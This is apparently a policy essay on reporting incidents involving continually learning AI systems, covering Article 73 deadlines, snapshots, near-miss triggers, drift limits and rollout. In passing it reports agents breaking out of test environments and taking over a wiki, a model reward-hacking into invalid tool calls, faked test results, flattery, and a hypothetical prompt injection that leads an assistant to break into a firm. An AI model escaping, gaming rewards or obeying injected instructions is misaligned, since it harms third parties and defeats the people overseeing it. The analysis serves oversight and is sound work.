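A report can help another developer with the same weakness only if somebody shares the details with them. The companies that used Irregular to test their models heard about their break-ins from Irregular itself. In the EU, a report goes to the AI Office or a national authority, and Article 73 requires it to be passed on to the Commission, but not to competitors. California's list of people who may receive a report doesn't include other developers. The yearly summary might reach them, but an anonymised entry may be too vague for a company to recognise its own software in it.

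Public statements can inform people whom private notices don't reach. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog." The Commission had received private notice, but it hadn't reached him.

A report has the most time to affect later versions, though how much time varies greatly. A report that arrives after 16 days could still influence the next release if releases come three weeks apart, but if the developer retrains every five hours, the next version is already being trained. The developer then has to pause training or correct whatever is teaching the model to misbehave. Only rolling back the weights may not fix the problem for long. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls because its reward favored them, so a restored version trained on the same reward could have learned to make them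 again.

### Is the reported version still there?

To work out why a system failed, and whether a fix works, investigators need the version that failed. If the system changes often, that version may no longer exist. The Commission's right to inspect a system's state doesn't help if the developer has overwritten that state.

Written records only partly substitute for access to the AI system involved in an incident. Providers must keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, according to act legal. Those documents can describe what a coding assistant did to a firm's server, but investigators need the assistant itself to test whether it would do the same thing again when given the same task.

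Developers should be able to afford to keep old weights. In the Fireworks AI comparison, successive versions differed by an average of 20.3 gibibytes, so a developer could store one full copy and then only the differences. With an update every five hours, 16 days of versions would take about 2,600 gibibytes, compared with about 80,000 if every version were stored in full. Sixty days of versions would take about 6,900 gibibytes, which would cost roughly $150 a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Other models may compress less well, but even ten times that sum is small for a leading developer.

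The rest of a snapshot is harder to save. Memory stores can hold private code and personal data that customers may want deleted. The websites and outside programs that an agent used may also have changed, and the developer can't save copies of everything an agent might use.

Even a perfect snapshot may not fail on the first try, because a model's answers are partly random. If the fault appears in a share $q$ of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

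$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Investigators need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 1% of replays. That is practical if they have the exact inputs and a safe copy of the environment. Without the inputs, they might have to search through ordinary sessions, and a fault that appears once in 10,000 of those would take about 30,000 attempts for the same chance.

*Evidence Preservation (Art. 73(6))*, a software vendor's technical documentation, recommends saving the system's state before or while stopping it, using scripts that do so automatically after any critical alert. This works when the alert comes quickly, but with an 11-day detection lag and updates every five hours, the script would save a version 53 updates later than the one that first failed. A developer of such a system needs to take snapshots routinely and keep them for at least as long as incidents usually go undetected.

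### Can a provider fix the system before telling anyone?

Article 73(6) requires providers to correct a problem without delay, but also to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system and could affect later evaluation of the causes. These requirements can conflict when a system updates itself or is still harming people.

Read literally, the restriction covers only an "investigation". A training cycle that starts automatically every five hours isn't one, so a provider could argue that its updates may continue. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, the restriction also covers overwriting training data and disabling monitoring tools. On that reading, a provider would have to pause training or inform the authorities before the next cycle, which might be only an hour away. Pausing is technically a configuration change too, but it protects the evidence.

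A more serious conflict arises when a quick fix might destroy evidence of the cause. If a provider discovers that its system is sending dangerous settings to a water plant, waiting to roll the system back could poison people. The provider doesn't need the authorities' approval, so it could email them two lines and start the rollback a minute later.

That works only if sending the email counts as "informing" the authorities, and neither Article 73 nor the draft guidance specifies this. OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal sat unread for about a day and a half, and a provider that had to wait for an official to open its message could face a similar delay. It would be strange to read a rule that demands corrective action "without delay" as an order to leave a dangerous system running, but the final guidance could settle this in one sentence.

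An exact copy of the system would remove most of the conflict, because rolling back the live version would then be much less likely to affect any later evaluation. The provider should still tell the authorities before the rollback, since it can't be certain that the copy includes everything they will need.

California's reporting section contains no similar restriction. A developer can fix its system before notifying the state, but the section doesn't require it to keep the faulty version.

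### Does the developer's own rollback do the preventing?

The report itself arguably prevents very little. OpenAI began to correct GPT-4o's excessive flattery on the night it recognised the problem, without an official telling it to. A developer that can roll back a model can protect people much faster than a Commission that was still reading replies after 136 days. Reporting might even make things worse if engineers spend the first few hours filling in forms.

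This argument is mostly right for the users of the faulty system, but it depends on the developer noticing the problem, wanting to fix it and choosing a fix that works. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI responded quickly to an alert by taking the affected software offline. That wasn't enough, and its agents were on the public internet three days later. An outside expert who asked what had changed before the tests resumed might have delayed the restart, though we can't know.

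A developer may also have little reason to undo a change that its customers like. If a coding assistant has become more willing to write attack code, most users will notice only that it refuses less often, and rolling back the change would annoy them. An authority doesn't have that commercial interest, and under Article 93 it can make a developer's promise to reduce a systemic risk binding. The commitment could outlast the version that caused the incident. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said of OpenAI's report on the German wiki that companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take.

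Reports can also reveal patterns that no single company can see. If four developers each report one break-in during a test, an authority reading all four may notice that the same outside firm ran the tests. The European Commission has begun to look across companies in this way. It says the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Euronews, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, wrote that the experts were worried about weak security practices at leading developers and about incidents that may go unreported. Unreported incidents would weaken this approach, because an authority can compare only the reports it receives.

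The best evidence that a warning can help another developer is that Anthropic searched its old test runs after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. But that announcement was public, and Irregular's notice came at about the same time. The case supports telling other developers quickly, though it provides little evidence about the value of a confidential report that stays in a regulator's files.

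So far, companies have voluntarily published much of the useful detail. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face break-in and allowed a third-party investigation, and that Anthropic published a detailed account of its incidents. Other developers could learn from those documents immediately. An authority would add to this only by obtaining facts that companies prefer to keep private, or by passing on warnings faster than the companies do.

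After the Hugging Face break-in, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, said companies should act to prevent harm instead of only correcting problems afterward. Prevention is surely better, but reporting is for cases where it has already failed once. A report can still prevent further harm, mainly to people whom the first developer's rollback can't protect.

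### One incident from start to finish

In this invented example, developer A sells a coding assistant to 300 firms. It has signed the Code, and its model counts as having systemic risk. Developer B, a competitor, has about as many customers. Both developers use the same web-browsing tool, which a third company makes.

| Time in February 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 | A adds the browsing tool to its assistant |
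| Wednesday 3, 2 p.m. | Hidden instructions on a web page lead the assistant to break into a logistics firm, copy its customer files and leave behind a program that copies new orders |
| Friday 5, 10 a.m. | The logistics firm finds A's name in its logs and calls |
| 10:30 a.m. | A saves a snapshot |
| 10:45 a.m. | A restores the scaffold without the tool for all its customers |
| 11:30 a.m. | A tells the logistics firm where to find the program, and the firm deletes it |
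| 4 p.m. | A sends the AI Office an incomplete first report and warns its own customers |
| Tuesday 9 | The AI Office warns other developers that use the tool, and B switches it off |
| Thursday 25 | A releases a corrected version of the tool, having added the attack to its tests |

The customer files had already been stolen before A knew anything. A stopped the ongoing theft by phoning the logistics firm and protected its other customers with a rollback. It did both before the report, so a shorter deadline wouldn't have changed either.

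The report helped developer B by warning it of the flaw. Suppose B's assistant also runs 6,000 sessions a day, with one break-in per 10,000 sessions. If A had taken its full five days to report and the AI Office had again taken four days to respond, the warning would have arrived on Sunday the 14th instead of Tuesday the 9th. B could have expected three more break-ins in those five extra days. If A had fixed its own product and told nobody, B might have learned about the flaw only from its first victim.

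Four days is an optimistic assumption for the AI Office, which has no legal deadline for such a warning and may not know which companies use the tool. A could have called the tool's maker on Friday afternoon, and the maker would have had a list of customers. That might well be the fastest way to reach B, but it would depend entirely on A's goodwill, and A might be reluctant to help a competitor or admit the break-in to a supplier.

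If the assistant had saved the web page's hidden instructions as a note, that note would have stayed in the customer's memory store after the rollback removed the tool. A would have had to search the snapshot for it, then check the other 299 customers' stores.

The snapshot is useful again before the release on the 25th. Suppose A replays the original task in an isolated copy of the environment and the assistant breaks in on 1% of attempts. A then runs the corrected version on the same task. If the correction had done nothing, there would be a less than 5% chance of 299 attempts in a row without a break-in. Without the snapshot, A would have to test the correction on a newer assistant, which might no longer be misled by that web page, for reasons unrelated to the correction.

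## Would shorter deadlines or different triggers work better?

Requiring a first notice within 24 hours would be an easy improvement on a 15-day deadline, and several EU laws outside AI already require one. Requiring developers to report near misses would probably prevent more harm, because the reporting period could start before anybody gets hurt. Proposals that deal directly with drift are more ambitious, but most have not been put into practice.

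| Proposal | What it would change | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| First notice within 24 hours | Shorter notification window | Yes, for cybersecurity in the EU |
| Reports of near misses | Clock starts before harm | Yes, for cybersecurity in the EU |
| Reports of capability changes above a set size | Clock starts before harm | Apparently not |
| Limits on drift, with a log of every update | Less change between evaluations | Not as a legal rule for AI |
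| Change plans approved in advance | Fewer unexpected changes | Yes, for medical software in the US |
| Gradual release with automatic rollback | Fewer users exposed, faster response | Yes, widely in the software industry |
| Testing and forecasting how a system will learn | Shorter detection lag | Only in early research |

### A first notice within 24 hours

EU cybersecurity laws split incident reporting into stages, so a company can send its first report before it knows much. NIS2 covers sectors such as energy and healthcare, DORA covers financial firms, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of hardware and software. The table draws on Springlex (2022) for NIS2, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) for DORA, and *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for the Cyber Resilience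 Act.

| Law | First notice | Fuller notice | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the fuller notice |
| DORA | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | 72 hours after the first notice | One month after the latest fuller notice |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the fuller notice, or 14 days after a fix exists for a flaw that attackers are using |

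A company can file a first notice within one day, before it has established the facts, because the notice requires very few of them. Under NIS2, the company must state, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. TechTarget quotes Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act under which manufacturers are expected to update their notifications "progressively" as they learn more. An AI developer could likewise begin by naming the system, describing the suspected harm and stating whether the system is still running, then add details later.

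Under a 24-hour rule, the Australian government would have learned of the Medicare case at least four weeks earlier, since OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell it. The rule would have made almost no difference in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI told the European Commission within about a day.

DORA has two other features worth copying. The first notice must include the date and time of detection, and the second notice must include when the incident occurred, so a supervisor can calculate the detection lag. California's short report includes the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. DORA also requires a firm that will miss a deadline to tell the authority beforehand and explain the delay.

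A firm that needs more than 24 hours to decide that an incident is major gets another four hours to report it after deciding, however long the decision took. An AI developer unsure whether a break-in was "serious" could delay its report in the same way. Counting the deadline from the first alert that staff investigate would prevent this, but would produce more reports about events that turn out to be trivial.

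According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, a copy of the relevant NIS2 articles, the authority should also answer an early warning within 24 hours where possible, giving initial feedback and, if the company asks, guidance. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models set no such target. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, one notice normally goes to ENISA and to the cybersecurity teams of every member state where the product is available, so officials don't have to spend time working out whom to tell.

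Short deadlines cost small companies more, since somebody has to be on call. DORA lets some smaller financial firms wait until noon on the next working day if a deadline falls on a weekend. That is reasonable for a small insurer, but an AI system can keep changing over the weekend. One that retrains every five hours would go through about 13 updates between 6 p.m. on Friday and noon on Monday. Few small companies train models large enough for SB 53 to cover, so the problem arises mostly under Article 73, which will also apply to small makers of high-risk systems.

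### Do companies meet the deadlines they already have?

Many medical-device manufacturers miss even a 30-day reporting deadline. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,432,548 reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, it compared the date the manufacturer learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results.

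| Time from awareness to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The press release's headline figure of over 1.2 million reports not submitted on time includes reports with missing or invalid dates. Only about 600,000 reports, 16% of those with usable dates, were definitely late. These late reports included 1,004 reports of deaths.

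Even a 180-day deadline would have left two-thirds of the late reports overdue, so the length of the deadline can't be the main problem. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. In the riskiest class of device, 22.4% of reports were late, compared with 6.9% in the safest class.

The study doesn't establish why manufacturers report late. HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* quotes the researchers' two possible explanations, that manufacturers knowingly withhold information or that they need time to verify events. The first has at least one troubling precedent. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, a newspaper investigation found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports before notifying the FDA about faulty foam in its breathing machines. The company recalled more than 15 million devices in 2021.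 The researchers think reporting on time is feasible, and they recommend warning letters and follow-up enforcement.

Everhart and colleagues studied one long deadline, so their results don't show how companies would behave under a 24-hour one. No published work seems to compare the quality of reports under short and long deadlines. The Cyber Resilience Act may eventually provide some evidence, but its reporting duty began only on 11 September 2026, the same month the reporting website launched (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), an article by the security vendor Greenbone, cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law, though a few large AI developers are unlikely to have that problem.

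Countries set different deadlines for reporting a death linked to a medical device. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* lists 24 hours in China, 10 days in Canada, generally 15 in Japan and 30 in the United States.

Regulators sometimes decide that their first choice was too strict. A Council of the EU document explains that the supervisors who drafted DORA's limits loosened several after a public consultation. They gave firms at least 72 more hours for the final report and let them file reports due on a weekend by noon on the next working day, instead of within its first hour. EU governments now also want to relax the rules on personal data breaches. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their position on 21 October, and Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that it includes longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must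 report. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A proposal for 24-hour AI reports would therefore go against EU governments' current preference for looser reporting rules.

### Reporting near misses

Changing what triggers a report could matter more than shortening the deadline. California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois require actual harm in nearly every case, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met their definition.

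EU cybersecurity law is broader, covering potential as well as actual harm. Under NIS2, an incident counts if it has caused or could cause severe disruption, according to ENISA's timeline. The Cyber Resilience Act also covers incidents that could affect a product's ability to protect important data, according to Freshfields. Under DORA, reporting threats is voluntary, but a firm that reports one is asked to state which criteria for a major incident the threat would have met if it had materialised.

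A near-miss reporting rule could have warned the AI Office before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took the affected software offline after an alert on 5 July 2026, three days before its agents reached the public internet. A 24-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to notify the Office by 6 July, while there was still time to ask what the company had fixed. However, the Office might not have asked, and it had no enforcement powers until August.

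A near-miss rule also depends on staff recognising a near miss. The on-call staff who let the test continue after the 27 June alert would presumably not have filed a report.

A broad trigger could also produce more reports than an office could read. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a report in May 2026 covering 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these included escapes from test environments and faked results. An office could read 44 reports, but if developers had to report every faked test result across millions of sessions, the important ones would be hard to find.

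A sensible rule would reserve the 24-hour notice for serious, easily identified events, such as an agent leaving its test environment or using a password nobody gave it. Developers could log the rest and send the totals every month. METR proposes a similar approach to investigations, in which companies should log all such incidents and independent researchers should lead or review deep investigations of the worst. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts. Investigators would need to run the models involved, so developers would have to keep snapshots of them.

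### Reporting a capability change

A rule could also require a developer to report when its system becomes much more capable, even if nothing has gone wrong. The developer would run the same dangerous-capability tests on a fixed schedule and notify the authority within 72 hours if the score had changed by more than a set amount since the last version that evaluators assessed. The Code of Practice requires an updated Model Report after a material change, but the AI Office might wait five weeks for it. With a short notice, the Office would know within days that the system had changed and that tests were under way.

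Wei and Heim give another reason for such a trigger. They point out that new capabilities may emerge unexpectedly after deployment and create types of incident that nobody anticipated. A law that lists reportable incidents can't easily include them.

Choosing how large a change should trigger a report is difficult. Suppose the threshold is a gain of 10 percentage points on a set of hacking tasks. A model that goes from 50% to 61% would trigger a report, though it may only have become more reliable at easy tasks. One that goes from 1% to 6% wouldn't, even if it had completed a full attack on a company network for the first time. Naming the tasks that matter, such as that full attack, would work better than using an average score.

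If only a measured change triggers the duty to report, companies would also have a reason to test less often, since that is the easiest way to avoid reporting. The rule would therefore have to specify the tests and their schedule as well as the threshold, and somebody would have to replace the tests as they became too easy for the models.

### Limits on how far a system may drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested four possible responses to systems that learn after release, while admitting that none is fully developed. The first, a drift bound, would require a deployed system to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. If $S_0$ is the tested system, $S_t$ the system at time $t$ and $d$ a measure of the distance between them, the rule is

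$$d(S_0, S_t) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest drift allowed. Crossing the limit would automatically trigger a new evaluation. Because the comparison is always with $S_0$, a developer couldn't get around the limit by making many small updates.

A trigger based on $d$ needs an agreed way to measure it, and there isn't one yet. Comparing weights is not enough, because behaviour can change while the weights stay the same. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, saved notes nearly halved an agent's refusal rate, though the distance between the old and new weights was zero. Comparing behaviour makes more sense, but someone has to choose which behaviour to compare.

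A limit on behaviour also has to allow for chance. With 240 harmful requests per test, a drop in refusals of less than about five points could easily be noise. A developer that retrained every five hours and tested each version would make about 34 comparisons a week and, by the usual statistical standard, should expect one or two false alarms a week even if the system's behaviour never changed. Repeating a suspicious test with more requests would remove most of these with little extra effort.

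A regulator could begin without agreement on a perfect measure. It could set limits on drift in a few behaviours that everyone considers important, such as refusing to write attack code, and add others later. Drift in other behaviours would go unnoticed, as it does now.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model that keeps learning might learn from its evaluations how to pass them. Developers could at least switch off learning during a test. More speculatively, the essay suggests looking inside the model to check that the mechanisms behind its refusals still exist, which developers could do after every update. Current methods for doing this assume that the model doesn't change.

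**Update logs**, the second suggestion, would record what a system learned and when. Combined with snapshots, they could make an investigation much faster, though they don't prevent anything by themselves. Suppose a fault appeared in the last 360 versions and stayed. Investigators could test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the first failure, and repeat until they found the first faulty version, within nine rounds.

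The third is to keep the parts of a system that enforce safety separate from the parts that learn. Shao and colleagues' result is discouraging here too, because their agent's safety training lost much of its effect even though it remained unchanged in the weights.

The last suggestion, continuous certification, would let regulators see a model's behaviour in real time, which in theory could cut the notification window to zero. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for this kind of monitoring, but warns that monitoring individual users' versions could raise real privacy concerns. For example, a coding assistant's memory store may contain a firm's private code. Giving a regulator only test scores would protect privacy better, but a unit of 36 people still couldn't watch thousands of separate systems, so software would have to do most of the monitoring.

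### Change plans approved in advance

A 2022 law lets manufacturers of medical software get FDA authorisation for planned updates in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though any other significant change still needs one.

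The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes to high-risk systems. The main difference is that the FDA checks the plan in the United States, while in the EU the provider usually checks its own.

Such plans let an official and a company agree beforehand which changes are acceptable, so an unplanned change stands out, but they wouldn't speed up any report. They suit software with one job, such as a program that finds tumours in scans, because its maker can state how often it may miss one. The maker of a general coding assistant can't list everything the assistant might learn to do. The maker could list limits instead of changes, but would then need the same measure of drift that a drift bound does.

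Incident reports provide little evidence of how safely medical AI changes in use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found only 943 adverse event reports linked to 823 devices from 2010 to 2023. This could mean that the devices are very safe, or that doctors rarely realise software contributed to a mistake. An editorial published with Everhart and colleagues' study argues for active surveillance using data from routine care, instead of waiting for manufacturers to send reports. The same argument applies to drift, which may never produce an event that anybody thinks to report.

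### Gradual release with automatic rollback

Software companies often release an update to a small share of users first and withdraw it automatically if errors rise. This can reduce the response time to minutes because no official has to act.

Suppose a coding assistant handles 6,000 sessions a day, and its developer uses a new version in 5% of them, or 300 sessions. If the new version causes harm in 1% of its sessions, there is a 95% chance that the developer will have at least one case to detect on the first day. About three sessions would be harmful that day, compared with about 60 if every session used the new version.

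Rare faults would still be missed. If harm occurs once in 10,000 sessions, it takes about 100 days to have the same 95% chance of seeing it. A developer that updates every five hours would see only about 60 sessions of each version, giving it less than a 50% chance of seeing even the more common fault. To improve those odds, it would have to update less often, but live training works best on fresh data.

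The trial also has to last longer than it takes to notice the problem. OpenAI did not recognise GPT-4o's excessive flattery until two days after every user had the update.

Automatic rollback needs a signal that a computer can read, such as crashes or flagged content. If an assistant becomes more willing to help with attacks, user satisfaction may rise, so satisfaction signals could miss the problem. A developer could add a refusal test to the signals with little effort. Memory stores would still be a problem because each note takes effect as soon as the system saves it, so the developer can't release it in stages.

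### Can developers predict how a system will learn?

Pacchiardi and colleagues want to find dangerous paths before a system takes them. Their plan has two parts:

1. Before release, evaluators put copies of the system through long simulated histories with different users, including hostile ones. At regular intervals they suspend learning and test what the system can do and how it tends to behave.
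2. They use the results to train a monitor. After release, the monitor looks at a system's current state and upcoming inputs, and forecasts whether its behaviour will cross a line.

If predicting changes in a model's behaviour worked, a warning would come before the fault, and detection lag could become negative. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one early example, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates within a conversation. Nobody appears to have made such predictions for a deployed product over months.

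They are frank about what could go wrong. Small differences in experience might grow into large differences in behaviour. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference $\varepsilon_0$ grows roughly as

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0 e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the speed. If the difference doubled every day, measuring the system's starting state ten times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 3.3 days. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent offers a hint of this sensitivity, since one well-rated refund seems to have changed how it treated later customers.

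A second worry is that simulations might miss a stable pattern of bad behaviour that real use eventually reaches. Even many good runs can't rule out such a pattern, though one bad run is enough to prove it exists. An attacker could search for it. The system might also recognise the simulation and behave differently.

Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that these obstacles may be mild, and that developers can design systems to avoid them. A system could stop learning once it reached the limit of reliable forecasts, until somebody retested it. A "circuit-breaker" could pause or undo learning when the monitor lost confidence. Both are sensible, and the pause could work even with a fairly crude monitor. But both are voluntary, as Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge, and a company whose product improves by learning would lose some of that improvement each time it paused.

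### What have companies and governments promised?

None of the recent promises appears to include a reporting time. After outsiders discovered that its agents had taken over a German wiki, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would produce a disclosure framework within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes the gap the framework should fill, which is misaligned behaviour that causes no security incident or measurable harm. The EU's Code doesn't clearly cover this behaviour either, and a framework that did would be broader than any current law.

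OpenAI made further promises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), including to work with the Australian government on how developers identify and disclose such behaviour, but it set no specific deadline for telling a victim. In July, it had also promised a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI did later publish that report.

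Leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, committing to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. Their account includes no deadline for reporting incidents. An earlier White House plan had no process for public incident reporting in the final copy shown to companies in August, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

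Australia has gone furthest towards a new trigger. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident*, reports that the government backs all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare break-in. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Such reporting could cover near misses and harmless escapes, but the government has agreed only to consider it, and the recommendation doesn't specify a deadline.
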